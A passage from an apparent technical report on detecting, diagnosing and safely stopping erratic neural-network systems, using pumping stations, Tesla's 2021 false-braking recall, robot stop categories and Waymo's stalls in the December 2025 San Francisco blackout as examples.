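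The monitor adjusts its alarm threshold separately, and only after successful attempts. The threshold rises by 0.045 if the monitor raised an alarm during the attempt and falls by 0.005 if it did not. These changes balance when one success in ten triggers a false alarm. If the threshold also moved after failures, correct alarms would push it up. In one set of simulations, a version that worked this way flagged only 29 per cent of failures, compared with 94 per cent for the version that adjusted its threshold only after successes.

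In the simulations, between 8 and 9 per cent of successful attempts set off false alarms overall, but the rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when the lighting and the objects changed together. The real recordings provide no useful estimate because the researchers had only five attempts to use in setting the first threshold.

Jadhav and colleagues have not yet run the monitor on a live robot. If the robot stopped at every alarm, nobody would find out whether the attempt would have succeeded, so the monitor would lose the labels most important for training it. An operator could collect these labels by letting some harmless attempts continue after an alarm.

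### Do more monitors mean more ignored alerts?

Each additional monitor adds false alarms, and people who receive too many tend to ignore all alerts, as Meta's engineers did when they silenced alerts about missing data. Suppose 17 pumping stations each have four CUSUM monitors, and each monitor raises one false alarm a month. The operator then receives 68 false alarms a month. If one real fault also triggers an alert, fewer than 2 per cent of that month's alerts are genuine. Adding a fifth monitor to every station could make the operator more likely to miss the fault.

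One response is to limit the total false alarm rate across all the monitors. If the total is to stay at one a month, each of the 68 monitors can average only one false alarm every 68 months. This requires raising the alarm threshold h from 12.9 to 17.1, which increases the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 26 to 35 seconds. The increase is small because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h.

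Betting monitors need the same correction, because the guarantee of Timans and colleagues covers only one monitor over time. With δ = 0.1 and 17 independent monitors, the probability of at least one false alarm could be as high as 83 per cent. Dividing δ by the number of monitors solves this, but it makes detection slow when labels are rare. For 68 monitors, the stake has to reach 680 instead of 10. On the recycling belt, when 40 per cent of the answers are wrong, this adds about 15 checks to the ten already needed, or more than two weeks at one label a day.

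Another reply is that some alerts can be reviewed later instead of interrupting someone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals could log D3M's alerts for a committee or data specialist to review periodically. They also point out that the choice of batch size depends partly on alert fatigue, since smaller batches give earlier but less reliable warnings. A similar division would suit the pumping stations, where a shift in room temperature could wait for a weekly review, but a sudden silence from the anomaly detector should reach the operator at once.

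These replies answer most of the objection, but only if engineers test the false-alarm rates on their own data. The calculation for 68 monitors assumes that readings are independent. If they are correlated, one false alarm a month could become hundreds. Monitors can also react to the same event, so a cold spell might set off most of them within an hour. Combining those alerts into one message that lists the affected stations and when each alert began would spare the operator many separate messages and help the engineer start looking for the cause.

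## Diagnosing the cause remotely

An engineer who receives an alert from an unstaffed pumping station has to find the cause without inspecting the pump or sensor in person. It is safest to assume that the pump may be failing until evidence shows otherwise, because a real fault can produce the same alarms as a faulty network. The engineer should then run quick, easy tests before longer, more difficult ones, and tests that leave the system alone before tests that change it.

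### Saving the evidence

Restarting the computer is tempting because it often works, but it can erase the evidence along with the symptoms. Before a restart, the engineer should save:

- the raw sensor readings, from before the preprocessing fills gaps or clips extreme values
- the network's outputs and their timestamps
- the recurrent state, if the network has one
- a checksum of the weights in working memory, because a restart loads a fresh copy and removes any corrupted weight
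- the versions of the network, the software and the configuration files
- the time on the station's clock next to the correct time.

If the station's clock is five minutes slow, alarms that began three minutes after a software update will appear to have begun two minutes before it, and the engineer may wrongly rule out the update. *Retriever* (2026), which describes software for robots, treats the log as the authoritative record of what happened. If the software adds every message between components to the end of the log and never changes earlier entries, engineers can replay the whole sequence later.

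A slow connection limits how much data the station can send. If each one-second window holds 1,024 samples of two bytes, a day of vibration data takes up 177 megabytes. Sending it over a radio link that carries 20 kilobits a second would take almost 20 hours. Sending a day of anomaly scores, with one four-byte score per window, would take just over two minutes. The engineer can use the scores to find out when the trouble began, then request the ten minutes of raw data around that time, which would take about eight minutes to send. The station must therefore keep its raw data until someone requests it. Thirty days of raw data takes up 5.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

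### Dating the onset and comparing stations

If a CUSUM raised the alarm, the last time its sum was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the change began. The engineer compares this time with records of software releases, maintenance visits and events on site.

A match means more when the engineer knows the onset precisely. Suppose the company logs ten such events in a 30-day month, scattered at random. The chance that at least one of them falls in the 24 hours before an unrelated fault is

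1 − (29/30)<sup>10</sup> = 29 per cent,

so a match within a day is weak evidence. For a match within one hour, the chance is 1.4 per cent. The cause may also be much older than the first symptom, like the Fahrenheit feed that someone installs in January and that raises no alarm until March.

Comparing stations takes very little effort. If only one station is affected, the likely cause is its own sensor, computer, pump or surroundings. If the affected stations all run one software version, the release is suspect, and if they are all in one region, the weather or something else they share is suspect. Suppose five of the company's 17 stations have a new version and exactly those five are producing erratic output. There are 6,188 ways to choose five stations out of 17, so a coincidence is very unlikely. But if the company installed the new version in one valley first, those five stations also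 have the same weather, and the comparison can't show whether the version or the weather is the cause.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the engineer feeds the running system a stored input whose correct output is known. At the station, this could be a recorded window that should score 1.27. If it now scores 4.9, something has changed between the point where the window entered and the output.

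It is useful to be able to replay stored sensor readings at two points. Replaying them where live readings arrive tests the preprocessing, weights, software and chip together. If that test fails but one that starts at the network's own input passes, the fault is in the preprocessing. Neither test checks the sensor. If the network has a recurrent state, the engineer also has to save the current state first and start the test from a stored one. Otherwise the result depends on what the network processed earlier, and the test overwrites the current state, which is evidence.

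The test needs a tolerance for rounding. Some operations in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, can give slightly different results each time they run on a GPU. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites measurements in which the largest differences for the two worst operations were about three and five millionths. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the score might therefore be reasonable, but differences can grow from layer to layer, so engineers should run the test many times on a healthy machine before choosing a tolerance.

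One stored window can't test the whole network, because many ReLUs output 0 for any particular input, which hides errors in the weights connected to them. A set that includes windows from a healthy pump, a worn bearing and a cold room would test more of the network. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes an AI chip that regularly tests itself with four stored inputs and whichever weights it has loaded. If the chip passes, it will very likely calculate correctly with those weights, but circuits they don't use may still be defective. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) had already proposed a test with a single stored input for chips that calculate inside memory.

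### Replay

In a replay, the engineer runs the recorded readings through a reference machine in the office that has the same software, a clean copy of the weights and the saved recurrent state. If the alarms recur, the cause is probably in the readings, the saved state, the software or the weights as released, rather than in the station's chip. If the scores are normal, the possible causes are the station's hardware, a corrupted weight or a timing difference that the recording did not capture.

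Timing is a common problem in robots. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages. Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *RSLCPP* that ROS 2 can't guarantee the order in which these programs respond when computing times and communication delays vary. A replay can therefore differ from the original run. Their software keeps the order the same in simulations and gave identical results on different processors, usually without changes to the robot's own code.

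Replay has a more basic limit when the network controls a machine. If an engineer replays a robot's recorded readings through a corrected policy, the policy may command a different movement in the first second, but the later readings still come from the original movement. After that, the replay no longer represents anything that could have happened. The engineer can use replay to find the first bad command, but needs a simulator or the robot itself to test the correction.

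Once a recording reproduces the fault, engineers can shorten it by delta debugging. A program cuts the recording into parts, tests each part and what remains without it, and keeps any smaller input that still causes the failure. The program repeats this with finer cuts until it can't remove anything more. At the pumping station, if a single window is enough to cause the failure, the failure can't depend on a memory of earlier windows.

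Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted delta debugging to failures that don't occur on every run by running important candidate inputs many times instead of once. They tested the method in simulation on a lift-dispatching system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. In six lift scenarios with 30 runs per check, it removed between 83 and 96 per cent of the input on average, and the shortened inputs reproduced the failure in at least 95 per cent of runs.

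The shortened inputs often caused the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that sometimes sent the system down another path. But using too few runs per check can make the shortened inputs less reliable. On one of the wheeled robot's circuits, inputs shortened with ten runs per check reproduced the failure only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those shortened with 30.

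### Swapping components and searching the change history

The engineer can replace one component at a time in the replay, for example by using last month's software, clean weights, an empty recurrent state or the readings from a second thermometer. If the alarms stop, restoring the old component should bring them back. Changing several components at once might stop the alarms sooner, but the engineer would not learn which change stopped them.

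If last month's software works and today's doesn't, the engineer can find the change that introduced the fault by repeatedly testing the version halfway through the remaining changes. Each test eliminates about half of them, so six tests are always enough to search 40 changes.

Testing the middle version is best if every change is equally likely to have caused the fault, but recent changes are usually more likely causes. Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *BISCEPTER*, examined 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database. On average across the three projects, half of the bugs came from the latest 0.69 per cent of changes at the time of the report. A search guided by where earlier bugs had appeared in the history needed 26 per cent fewer tests on average. These projects have tens or hundreds of thousands of changes, so the 0.69 per cent figure can't apply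 to a history of 40 changes, but it still makes sense to start near the recent end.

The search assumes that every version before the change that introduced the fault is good and every later one is bad. *Time Travel* (2025) points out that this rarely holds in practice. If a bad version fails in only 30 per cent of runs, a single run will miss the fault 70 per cent of the time. Reducing that risk to 1 per cent takes 13 runs per version, so the six tests become up to 78 runs. A later change can also hide a fault for a while. In the case of Anthropic's masked bug, a search for the first version with wrong answers could have stopped at the removal of the workaround and missed the deeper bug.

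### A night of alarms at the pumping station

Suppose one station starts sending an alert every second at 02:14, after a software update reached all 17 stations at 02:00. The other 16 stations are behaving normally. The affected station passes the known-answer test, and its weight checksum is correct. On the reference machine, the recorded windows cause the same alarms with both the old software and the new. The update is therefore almost certainly not the cause.

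The readings really are unusual, so either the pump is vibrating more or the sensor is reading too high. According to the maintenance record, a technician replaced the accelerometer on Monday afternoon. The pump then stood idle until 02:14, which explains why the alarms did not start sooner. The measured vibration has doubled at every frequency since last week. A worn bearing usually adds vibration at particular frequencies, so the increase across all frequencies makes a sensor fault more likely. When the engineer halves the recorded readings and replays them, the highest score falls from 6.1 to 1.4. This would happen whatever had doubled the readings, so the test doesn't show whether the pump or the sensor is at fault.

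The engineer can use gravity to check the sensor without a visit. An accelerometer that registers gravity should read 1 g on its vertical axis when the pump is still. The old one did, but the new one read 2 g all Monday evening, because it produces twice the voltage for the same acceleration and nobody changed the scaling constant. Someone should still check the part number.

The table shows how far each result narrows the search. It assumes a single fault that is present throughout the tests.

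| Result | Causes it supports | Causes it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Only one station is affected | Its sensor, wiring, computer, pump or surroundings | Regional weather; a release that all stations run |
| All stations with one version are affected, in several regions | The release | Separate sensor or chip faults; weather |
| All stations in one region are affected, with several versions | Weather, the power supply or a shared connection | A release; a single sensor |
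| Weight checksum is wrong | Corrupted or wrong weights | None of the others, until a reload ends the alarms |
| Known-answer test fails from the raw readings but passes at the network's input | Preprocessing | The sensor; the weights |
| Both known-answer tests fail | Weights, inference software or chip | The sensor; the pump |
| Both known-answer tests pass | Sensor, wiring, pump, surroundings or recurrent state | A lasting fault in the parts the test exercises |
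| Replay in the office repeats the alarms | The readings, saved state, software or released weights | The station's chip |
| Replay in the office gives normal scores | The station's chip, a corrupted weight or timing | The readings alone |

### Tesla's false braking in October 2021

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), the company sent software release 2021.36.5.2 to cars in the limited early-access programme for Full Self-Driving (Beta) late on Saturday 23 October 2021. On Sunday morning, customers began reporting false collision warnings and unexpected automatic emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the warnings and emergency braking, rolled back the software, or did both.

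By Sunday evening, Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault deterministically, had identified the cause and had written a correction, release 2021.36.5.3. Teams tested the release through the night and could not make the fault recur. On Monday morning, Tesla began installing it and turned the disabled functions back on in the cars that had received it. On Tuesday, the company decided to issue a recall.

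The cause was a break in communication between two chips in the car. In Sentry Mode and Summon Standby Mode, one of them enters a low-power sleep. With the new release, the two chips could lose contact when the car woke up. The neural networks that processed video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should have. This could produce negative velocities for other vehicles, which set off the warnings and the braking.

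Tesla doesn't explain how inconsistent running led to negative velocities, but results arriving in the wrong order could cause them. Suppose a car ahead is pulling away, and three video frames taken 0.1 seconds apart put it at 40.0, 40.2 and 40.4 metres. Its relative velocity is 2 metres a second. If the software receives the last two results in the wrong order, it calculates (40.2 − 40.4) / 0.1 = −2 metres a second, as if the car were getting closer.

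Tesla filed an amended version of the report in December with the same cause and nearly the same timeline, but several facts had changed:

| | Filing of 29 October | Filing of 22 December |
|---|---|---|
| Cars affected | 11,704 | 11,728 |
| Cars with the correction | All but 17 | All, by 12 November |
| Customer reports | No number | 39, from 24 and 25 October |
| Faulty component | Not reported | Software version 2021.36.5.2 |

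Neither version explains the 24 extra cars. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars, so an engineer who checked a few dozen might easily have found nothing wrong. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

This diagnosis was unusually easy because the release was only hours old, few cars had it, customers noticed the braking immediately, and Tesla knew which version each car had. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct False FCWs or AEBs* (2021) instructs service centres to read the version number and update the car if it has the faulty version. The exact cause was harder to find because the fault depended on what the car had been doing before the drive. A car that had been awake all day would probably have passed a known-answer test, so logs of such a system need to include when each chip slept and woke. The account comes entirely from Tesla, which does not describe the test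 that reproduced the fault.

### When the same input gives a different output

Replay is most informative when a healthy system gives exactly the same output every time. Rounding can prevent this by making the sum of floating-point numbers depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1, 10<sup>20</sup> and −10<sup>20</sup>. Adding them from left to right gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change 10<sup>20</sup>, but adding the two large numbers first gives 0.1.

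The order in which a GPU adds numbers isn't usually random. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. But servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A language model's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even if the software always selects the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs can change the answers too.

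Since 2025, engineers have made exact repetition much more practical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for a popular inference program, which keeps the order of additions fixed. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode made the program 34 per cent slower on average, so LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20 per cent, and that the training system for the language model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that results don't need to be independent of batch size, because an exact rerun only requires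 each position in the text to use the same order of additions as it did the last time.

Comparing results with a reference machine is harder when that machine has a different chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested seven matrix multiplications on three types of GPU. Their method, which fixes the order of additions according to the size of the matrices, gave identical results on all three GPUs for all seven multiplications, whereas an earlier method that used 32-bit arithmetic to reduce rounding errors did so for none. Their method also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier one, but it covers only the layers that multiply by weights.

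Cooper and colleagues also found that one model's standard prompt included the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs. This caused divergence of up to 37.6 per cent between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. An engineer who replays a recording should therefore set the reference machine's clock to the time of the recording.

A pumping station's computations are easier to replay than a busy server's because the station processes one window at a time. Some small devices already repeat their results exactly. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that the neural-network processor in Apple's M1 chip produces identical bits when engineers rerun a program, recompile it or change the batch size. But *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) warns that two implementations can each repeat their results exactly and still disagree. The comparison then has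 to be statistical, as *DiFR* (2025) also concludes. The engineer could run 10,000 healthy windows on both machines, record how far the scores usually differ, and investigate only larger differences. It is probably simpler to keep a spare computer in the office that is identical to the station's.

### Other obstacles to diagnosis

Privacy rules can keep engineers from reading the inputs that caused a failure, as happened at Anthropic. Engineers can instead send their tests to the site, which runs the replay itself and returns only the scores and checksums. They may then miss something that would be obvious in the original recording.

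Intermittent faults may disappear before anyone connects to the machine, so the software has to save the evidence automatically when an alert begins, including data from the several minutes before it.

Swapping one component at a time can fail when there are several faults. If the doubled vibration and a Fahrenheit feed could each cause constant alarms on their own, correcting only one won't stop the alarms, and the engineer may wrongly rule out both. Testing every pair of ten components takes 45 more replays.

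### Dividing a change among several causes

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much each change contributed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. Suppose that after a hard winter the station's network misses ten more faults in every 100 than before. The cold room alone would account for two of them and a new pump alone for four, but together they cause ten. The method adds the changes in each possible order and averages the results:

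cold room: (2 + (10 − 4)) / 2 = 4

new pump: (4 + (10 − 2)) / 2 = 6

The shares always add up to the total. The method estimates what each change would do alone by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions. It needs correct answers from both periods, a known diagram of which variables affect which, and measurements of all those variables. The new conditions must also lie within the range of the old data. A room temperature of 68 never occurred before the Fahrenheit error, so no weighting of the old examples can reproduce it. The method suits gradual changes in a well-understood process better than sudden failures.

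Average performance can also hide a large drop on part of the data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates the effect of changes in the inputs from the effect of changes in the correct answers for the same inputs, then looks for subgroups in which either causes a large drop. At the station, such a subgroup might be the hours when the pump runs at full speed.

These calculations can be badly wrong if they don't distinguish a change in the world from a fault in the data feed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros, which doesn't affect whether they cancel.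 The researchers estimated the model's current performance by giving more weight to low-activity customers in the older data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate's average error was 0.01 when behaviour had changed, but 0.16 when the database was at fault. Assuming that performance had not changed would have given an error of 0.09 in the second case.

The researchers' own method simulates both kinds of change on old data with known answers. It generally gave the best estimates, and it also estimates how much each repair would help. In one simulated week, repairing a database fault that affected many records would have helped little, while correcting a less conspicuous error in the payment data would have helped most. The method missed a sharp drop in another week, when the share of customers who cancelled almost doubled, and the researchers could not establish the cause. They also inserted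 the data faults themselves and, in the main experiments, specified for the method which ones were present. The study therefore gives better evidence about which known fault to repair first than about how to find an unknown one.

### Connecting monitors to a map of the system

Telling these causes apart usually requires information from outside the network. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that use such information in monitoring. It gives the example of a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. If the cause is a temporary advertising campaign for older shoppers, the drop is harmless. A competitor's sale could make retraining necessary, and a change in the data format would need a repair. All three could trigger the same statistical alert, and the information needed to tell them apart is often scattered across chat messages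 and engineers' private notes.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single diagram that links the outside world, the data feed, the network and the decisions based on its output. When an alert arrives, software uses the diagram to try to identify which part of the system the change came from, then which component within that part, and finally whether a known change in the world could explain it. The possible results include "cannot determine".

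Such maps are sensible but mostly untested. The 2025 proposal illustrates the method with an invented company and does not measure whether engineers find causes faster. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, makes the same case that drift tests reveal little about causes and that maps could prevent unnecessary retraining, but it adds no new experiment. A map also becomes misleading if nobody updates it. For a pumping station, a single page listing each sensor's part number, scaling constant and last maintenance visit may be enough. If the alert at 02:14 had come with that page, the engineer would have seen the new accelerometer immediately.

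### When no cause turns up

If the tests don't identify a cause, the engineer should record it as "unknown" rather than name the last component replaced. The record should include when the erratic output began and ended, where the saved data are, and the result of every test, including those that passed. It should list the causes that remain possible and the measurement that would distinguish them next time. If the remaining possible causes are the chip and a loose cable, for example, the engineer could set the station to run a known-answer test as soon as the next alarm begins.

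The record should also state what people changed, including any restart, because the end of the alarms doesn't prove that a change worked. Suppose a fault has appeared at random about once every ten days, and a technician replaces the cable. Even if the cable wasn't the cause, the chance of ten days without a fault is e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37 per cent. The chance of 30 days without one is 5 per cent, so the engineer should keep the case open and the extra logging on for at least a month.

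## Stopping the system safely

An operator often has to stop erratic output before anyone has found its cause. Each way of stopping creates its own hazard, so the best choice depends on what the machine is doing.

### From muting the output to cutting the power

The mildest option is to mute the output, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts. While the output is muted, genuine faults go unreported unless someone takes over the monitoring. It is sensible to make the mute expire automatically, say after eight hours, in case the operator forgets about it.

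The software can limit the output without blocking all of it. At the pumping station, it could send one alert every ten minutes, stating how many windows triggered it, instead of 600 alerts. In a robot, it could limit how far each command moves a joint's target angle. With 50 commands a second and a limit of 0.02 radians per command, the target can move at most 1 radian (57 degrees) a second. This makes thrashing slower and weaker, but the arm can still move steadily in the wrong direction. An operator can also turn off a single function, as Tesla did when it disabled emergency braking on cars with a faulty software release.

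A stronger measure is to hand control to a fallback, which can be a simpler controller, a rule or a human procedure. If the network that adjusts the station's pump makes the water level swing up and down, a float switch could take over, turning the pump on when the water is high and off when it is low. The pump would probably wear faster because it would start and stop more often, but a float switch has no weights, memory or software updates that could go wrong.

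The operator can also bring the whole machine to a safe resting state, in which it can stay without harming anyone. A driverless car can park at the kerb, and a robot arm can put down its tray and fold up. For the pumping station, switching off the pump is not a safe resting state. If 30 litres of water flow in every second and the well has an area of 12 square metres, the level rises by

0.03 / 12 = 0.0025 metres a second,

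or 15 cm a minute. With 1.5 metres to spare, the well overflows after ten minutes. A technician who lives an hour away would arrive much too late, so the float switch has to take over automatically.

Cutting the power is the strongest option because it works even if all the software has failed, but momentum and gravity still act on the equipment, and any incoming water keeps flowing.

### Three categories of stop

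IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power that drives the motors.

| Category | Power to the motors | A suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | A recycling belt |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | A robot arm carrying a tray of glasses |
| 2 | On even after the machine has stopped | A balancing robot waiting for someone to pass |

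If the power is cut to a conveyor belt carrying bottles, friction stops the belt within a short distance and the bottles stay on it. A robot arm carrying a tray of glasses needs power to slow down gently, because a sudden stop would throw the glasses off. A balancing robot needs power to its motors to stay upright.

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. In a category 2 stop the motors still have power, so a fault could set them moving again.

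A category 1 stop depends on a working controller. If the controller is also the source of the erratic output, the arm may keep thrashing. Engineers can add a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the arm has stopped. Some glasses may break, but the timer limits how long the arm could hit someone.

### Robots that need power to stand

To estimate how quickly a balancing robot falls after a power cut, treat it as a rigid pole with all its mass at a height l above the floor. Gravity makes a small tilt θ grow as

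θ(t) = θ<sub>0</sub> cosh(t√(g/l)),

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the tilt when the power goes off and g is 9.8 m/s². If the mass is 1 metre up and the robot is leaning by 1 degree, the tilt reaches 30 degrees after about 1.3 seconds. A real robot would probably go down sooner because its knees would fold. If the centre of mass of a 47-kilogram robot drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 320 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from more than three metres.

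Footage from May 2025 of a Unitree H1 thrashing in a Chinese factory shows an easier case, because the robot was hanging from a frame. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, the robot suddenly began to flail its arms, and two engineers dodged the blows. The movements made the suspension slip, but one engineer repositioned it and switched the robot off. Nobody was hurt. The frame held the robot's weight, so it could lose power without falling on anyone, but the engineer had to work close to the thrashing robot to switch it off.

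OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* adds that the robot knocked over the computer controlling it and that only a complete power shutdown ended the incident. The summary is AI-generated, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, a stop command sent from that computer might no longer have reached the robot. In any case, an emergency switch should be separate from the control computer and out of reach of the robot's limbs. The cause is still unknown. heise online suspects an error in the code, while the OECD entry attributes the incident to algorithms meant to rebalance the robot, and neither cites logs.

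A free-standing robot could use a category 1 stop, in which it kneels or sits down before the power goes off. This requires a separate controller, because the policy that normally moves its legs may be the part that has failed.

No finished international safety standard covers such robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes a draft, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance on legs or wheels and could become unstable without power. The draft was at the committee stage in June 2026 and excludes robots in homes and in places open to the public. In its proposal, ISO explained that its existing standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and that its standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards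 for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028, and until then manufacturers have to make their own case that a stop is safe.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A fallback is useful only if it takes over in time. In the Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a machine has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove is safe, and a simpler one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller just before it would be too late for that controller to prevent an accident.

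Suppose a neural network steers a cart through a warehouse at 2 m/s. The fallback simply brakes at 2 m/s², and the switch takes 0.5 seconds. The cart first travels at full speed during the delay and then slows to a halt, so it needs

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 + 1 = 2 metres.

If the nearest obstacle is 2 metres ahead, the monitor has to switch immediately. At 4 m/s the cart would need 6 metres to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

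The calculation assumes that the cart keeps a constant speed during the delay, but a faulty network might make it accelerate. If the cart can accelerate at 1 m/s², it could cover 1.125 metres in the half second and reach 2.5 m/s, and braking would then take another 1.56 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch at 2.69 metres to be safe whatever the network outputs.

An advantage of this method is that the monitor needs only the cart's position and speed and a reliable figure for its braking performance. It doesn't have to check whether the network's output is correct, so the method works even if nobody can interpret the network, and engineers can replace the network without repeating the whole safety analysis.

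The protection depends on how accurate those numbers are. On a wet floor the brakes might slow the cart at only 1 m/s², which makes the stopping distance 3 metres even if the cart doesn't speed up before braking. A monitor set to 2.69 metres would then act too late. The network and the monitor may also share a sensor. If a dirty range finder places a shelf half a metre too far away, both will overestimate the distance. Engineers can give the monitor its own sensor and assume the worst floor, but a cart that must keep 3 metres clear at 2 m/s has to slow down in every narrow aisle.

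Simplex also relies on the simple controller to bring the system to a safe state. Standing still is usually safe for the cart in a warehouse, but it may not be for a car on a public road.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, Fortune reports. During the outage, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the company's remote staff. Taxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the crossing, and other drivers swerved around them.

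During the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must count stops rather than cars, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The figure also doesn't show how often the cars failed at traffic lights that had lost power, since some may have been stuck behind other cars.

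People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets.

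Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It brought the parked cars back to its depots in waves, because a thousand cars returning at once would have made the traffic worse.

### How the backlog could have grown

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't reconstruct the real queue. A hypothetical example can still show how quickly a queue can form.

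Suppose 1,000 cars are driving and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request for help once every 100 minutes, which makes ten requests a minute, half of what the staff can handle. In a blackout each moving car sends one every 25 minutes, so 40 requests arrive each minute and the queue starts to grow by 20 a minute.

The growth slows down because a waiting car sends no further requests. If Q cars are waiting, the queue stops growing when

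(1,000 − Q) / 25 = 20,

which gives Q = 500. Half the fleet is then standing still at any moment.

| Minutes since the lights went out | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 165 | 8 minutes |
| 30 | 349 | 17 minutes |
| 60 | 455 | 23 minutes |
| Several hours | 500 | 25 minutes |

If the company takes the moving cars off the road after ten minutes and they send no more requests, the staff clear the queue in about eight minutes. If the company waits an hour, clearing the queue takes 23 minutes. Doubling the staff or halving the rate at which the software sends requests would prevent a lasting queue. This model leaves out the congestion that waiting cars cause.

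### Critics and Waymo's response

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not appear to have failed during the San Francisco outage. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not cope with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He worries more about an earthquake, when stalled cars could block rescuers all over the city. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

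In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects to calling a halt in a live traffic lane a safe state. The industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue, and Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He also speculates that companies badly manage the queue of requests from stopped cars. Some of the robotaxis in pictures of the jams were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could give a car permission to drive when it has no room to move.

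At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" during the power outage, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company said that it can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals don't need to request confirmation. It has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It did not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

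The update should shorten the queue considerably if most requests were about dark signals. But the cars now cross without a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they can usually do this well. The update also helps only in emergencies that Waymo has anticipated. A flood or an earthquake would prompt different requests, and the cars might all send them at the same time.

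Koopman's demand for an earlier pause seems right, although it would have left more people without a ride home, since the city's trains were also running a reduced service that evening. Waymo could have reduced that number by refusing new trips while letting cars finish the ones they had begun.

### Withdrawing from the freeways

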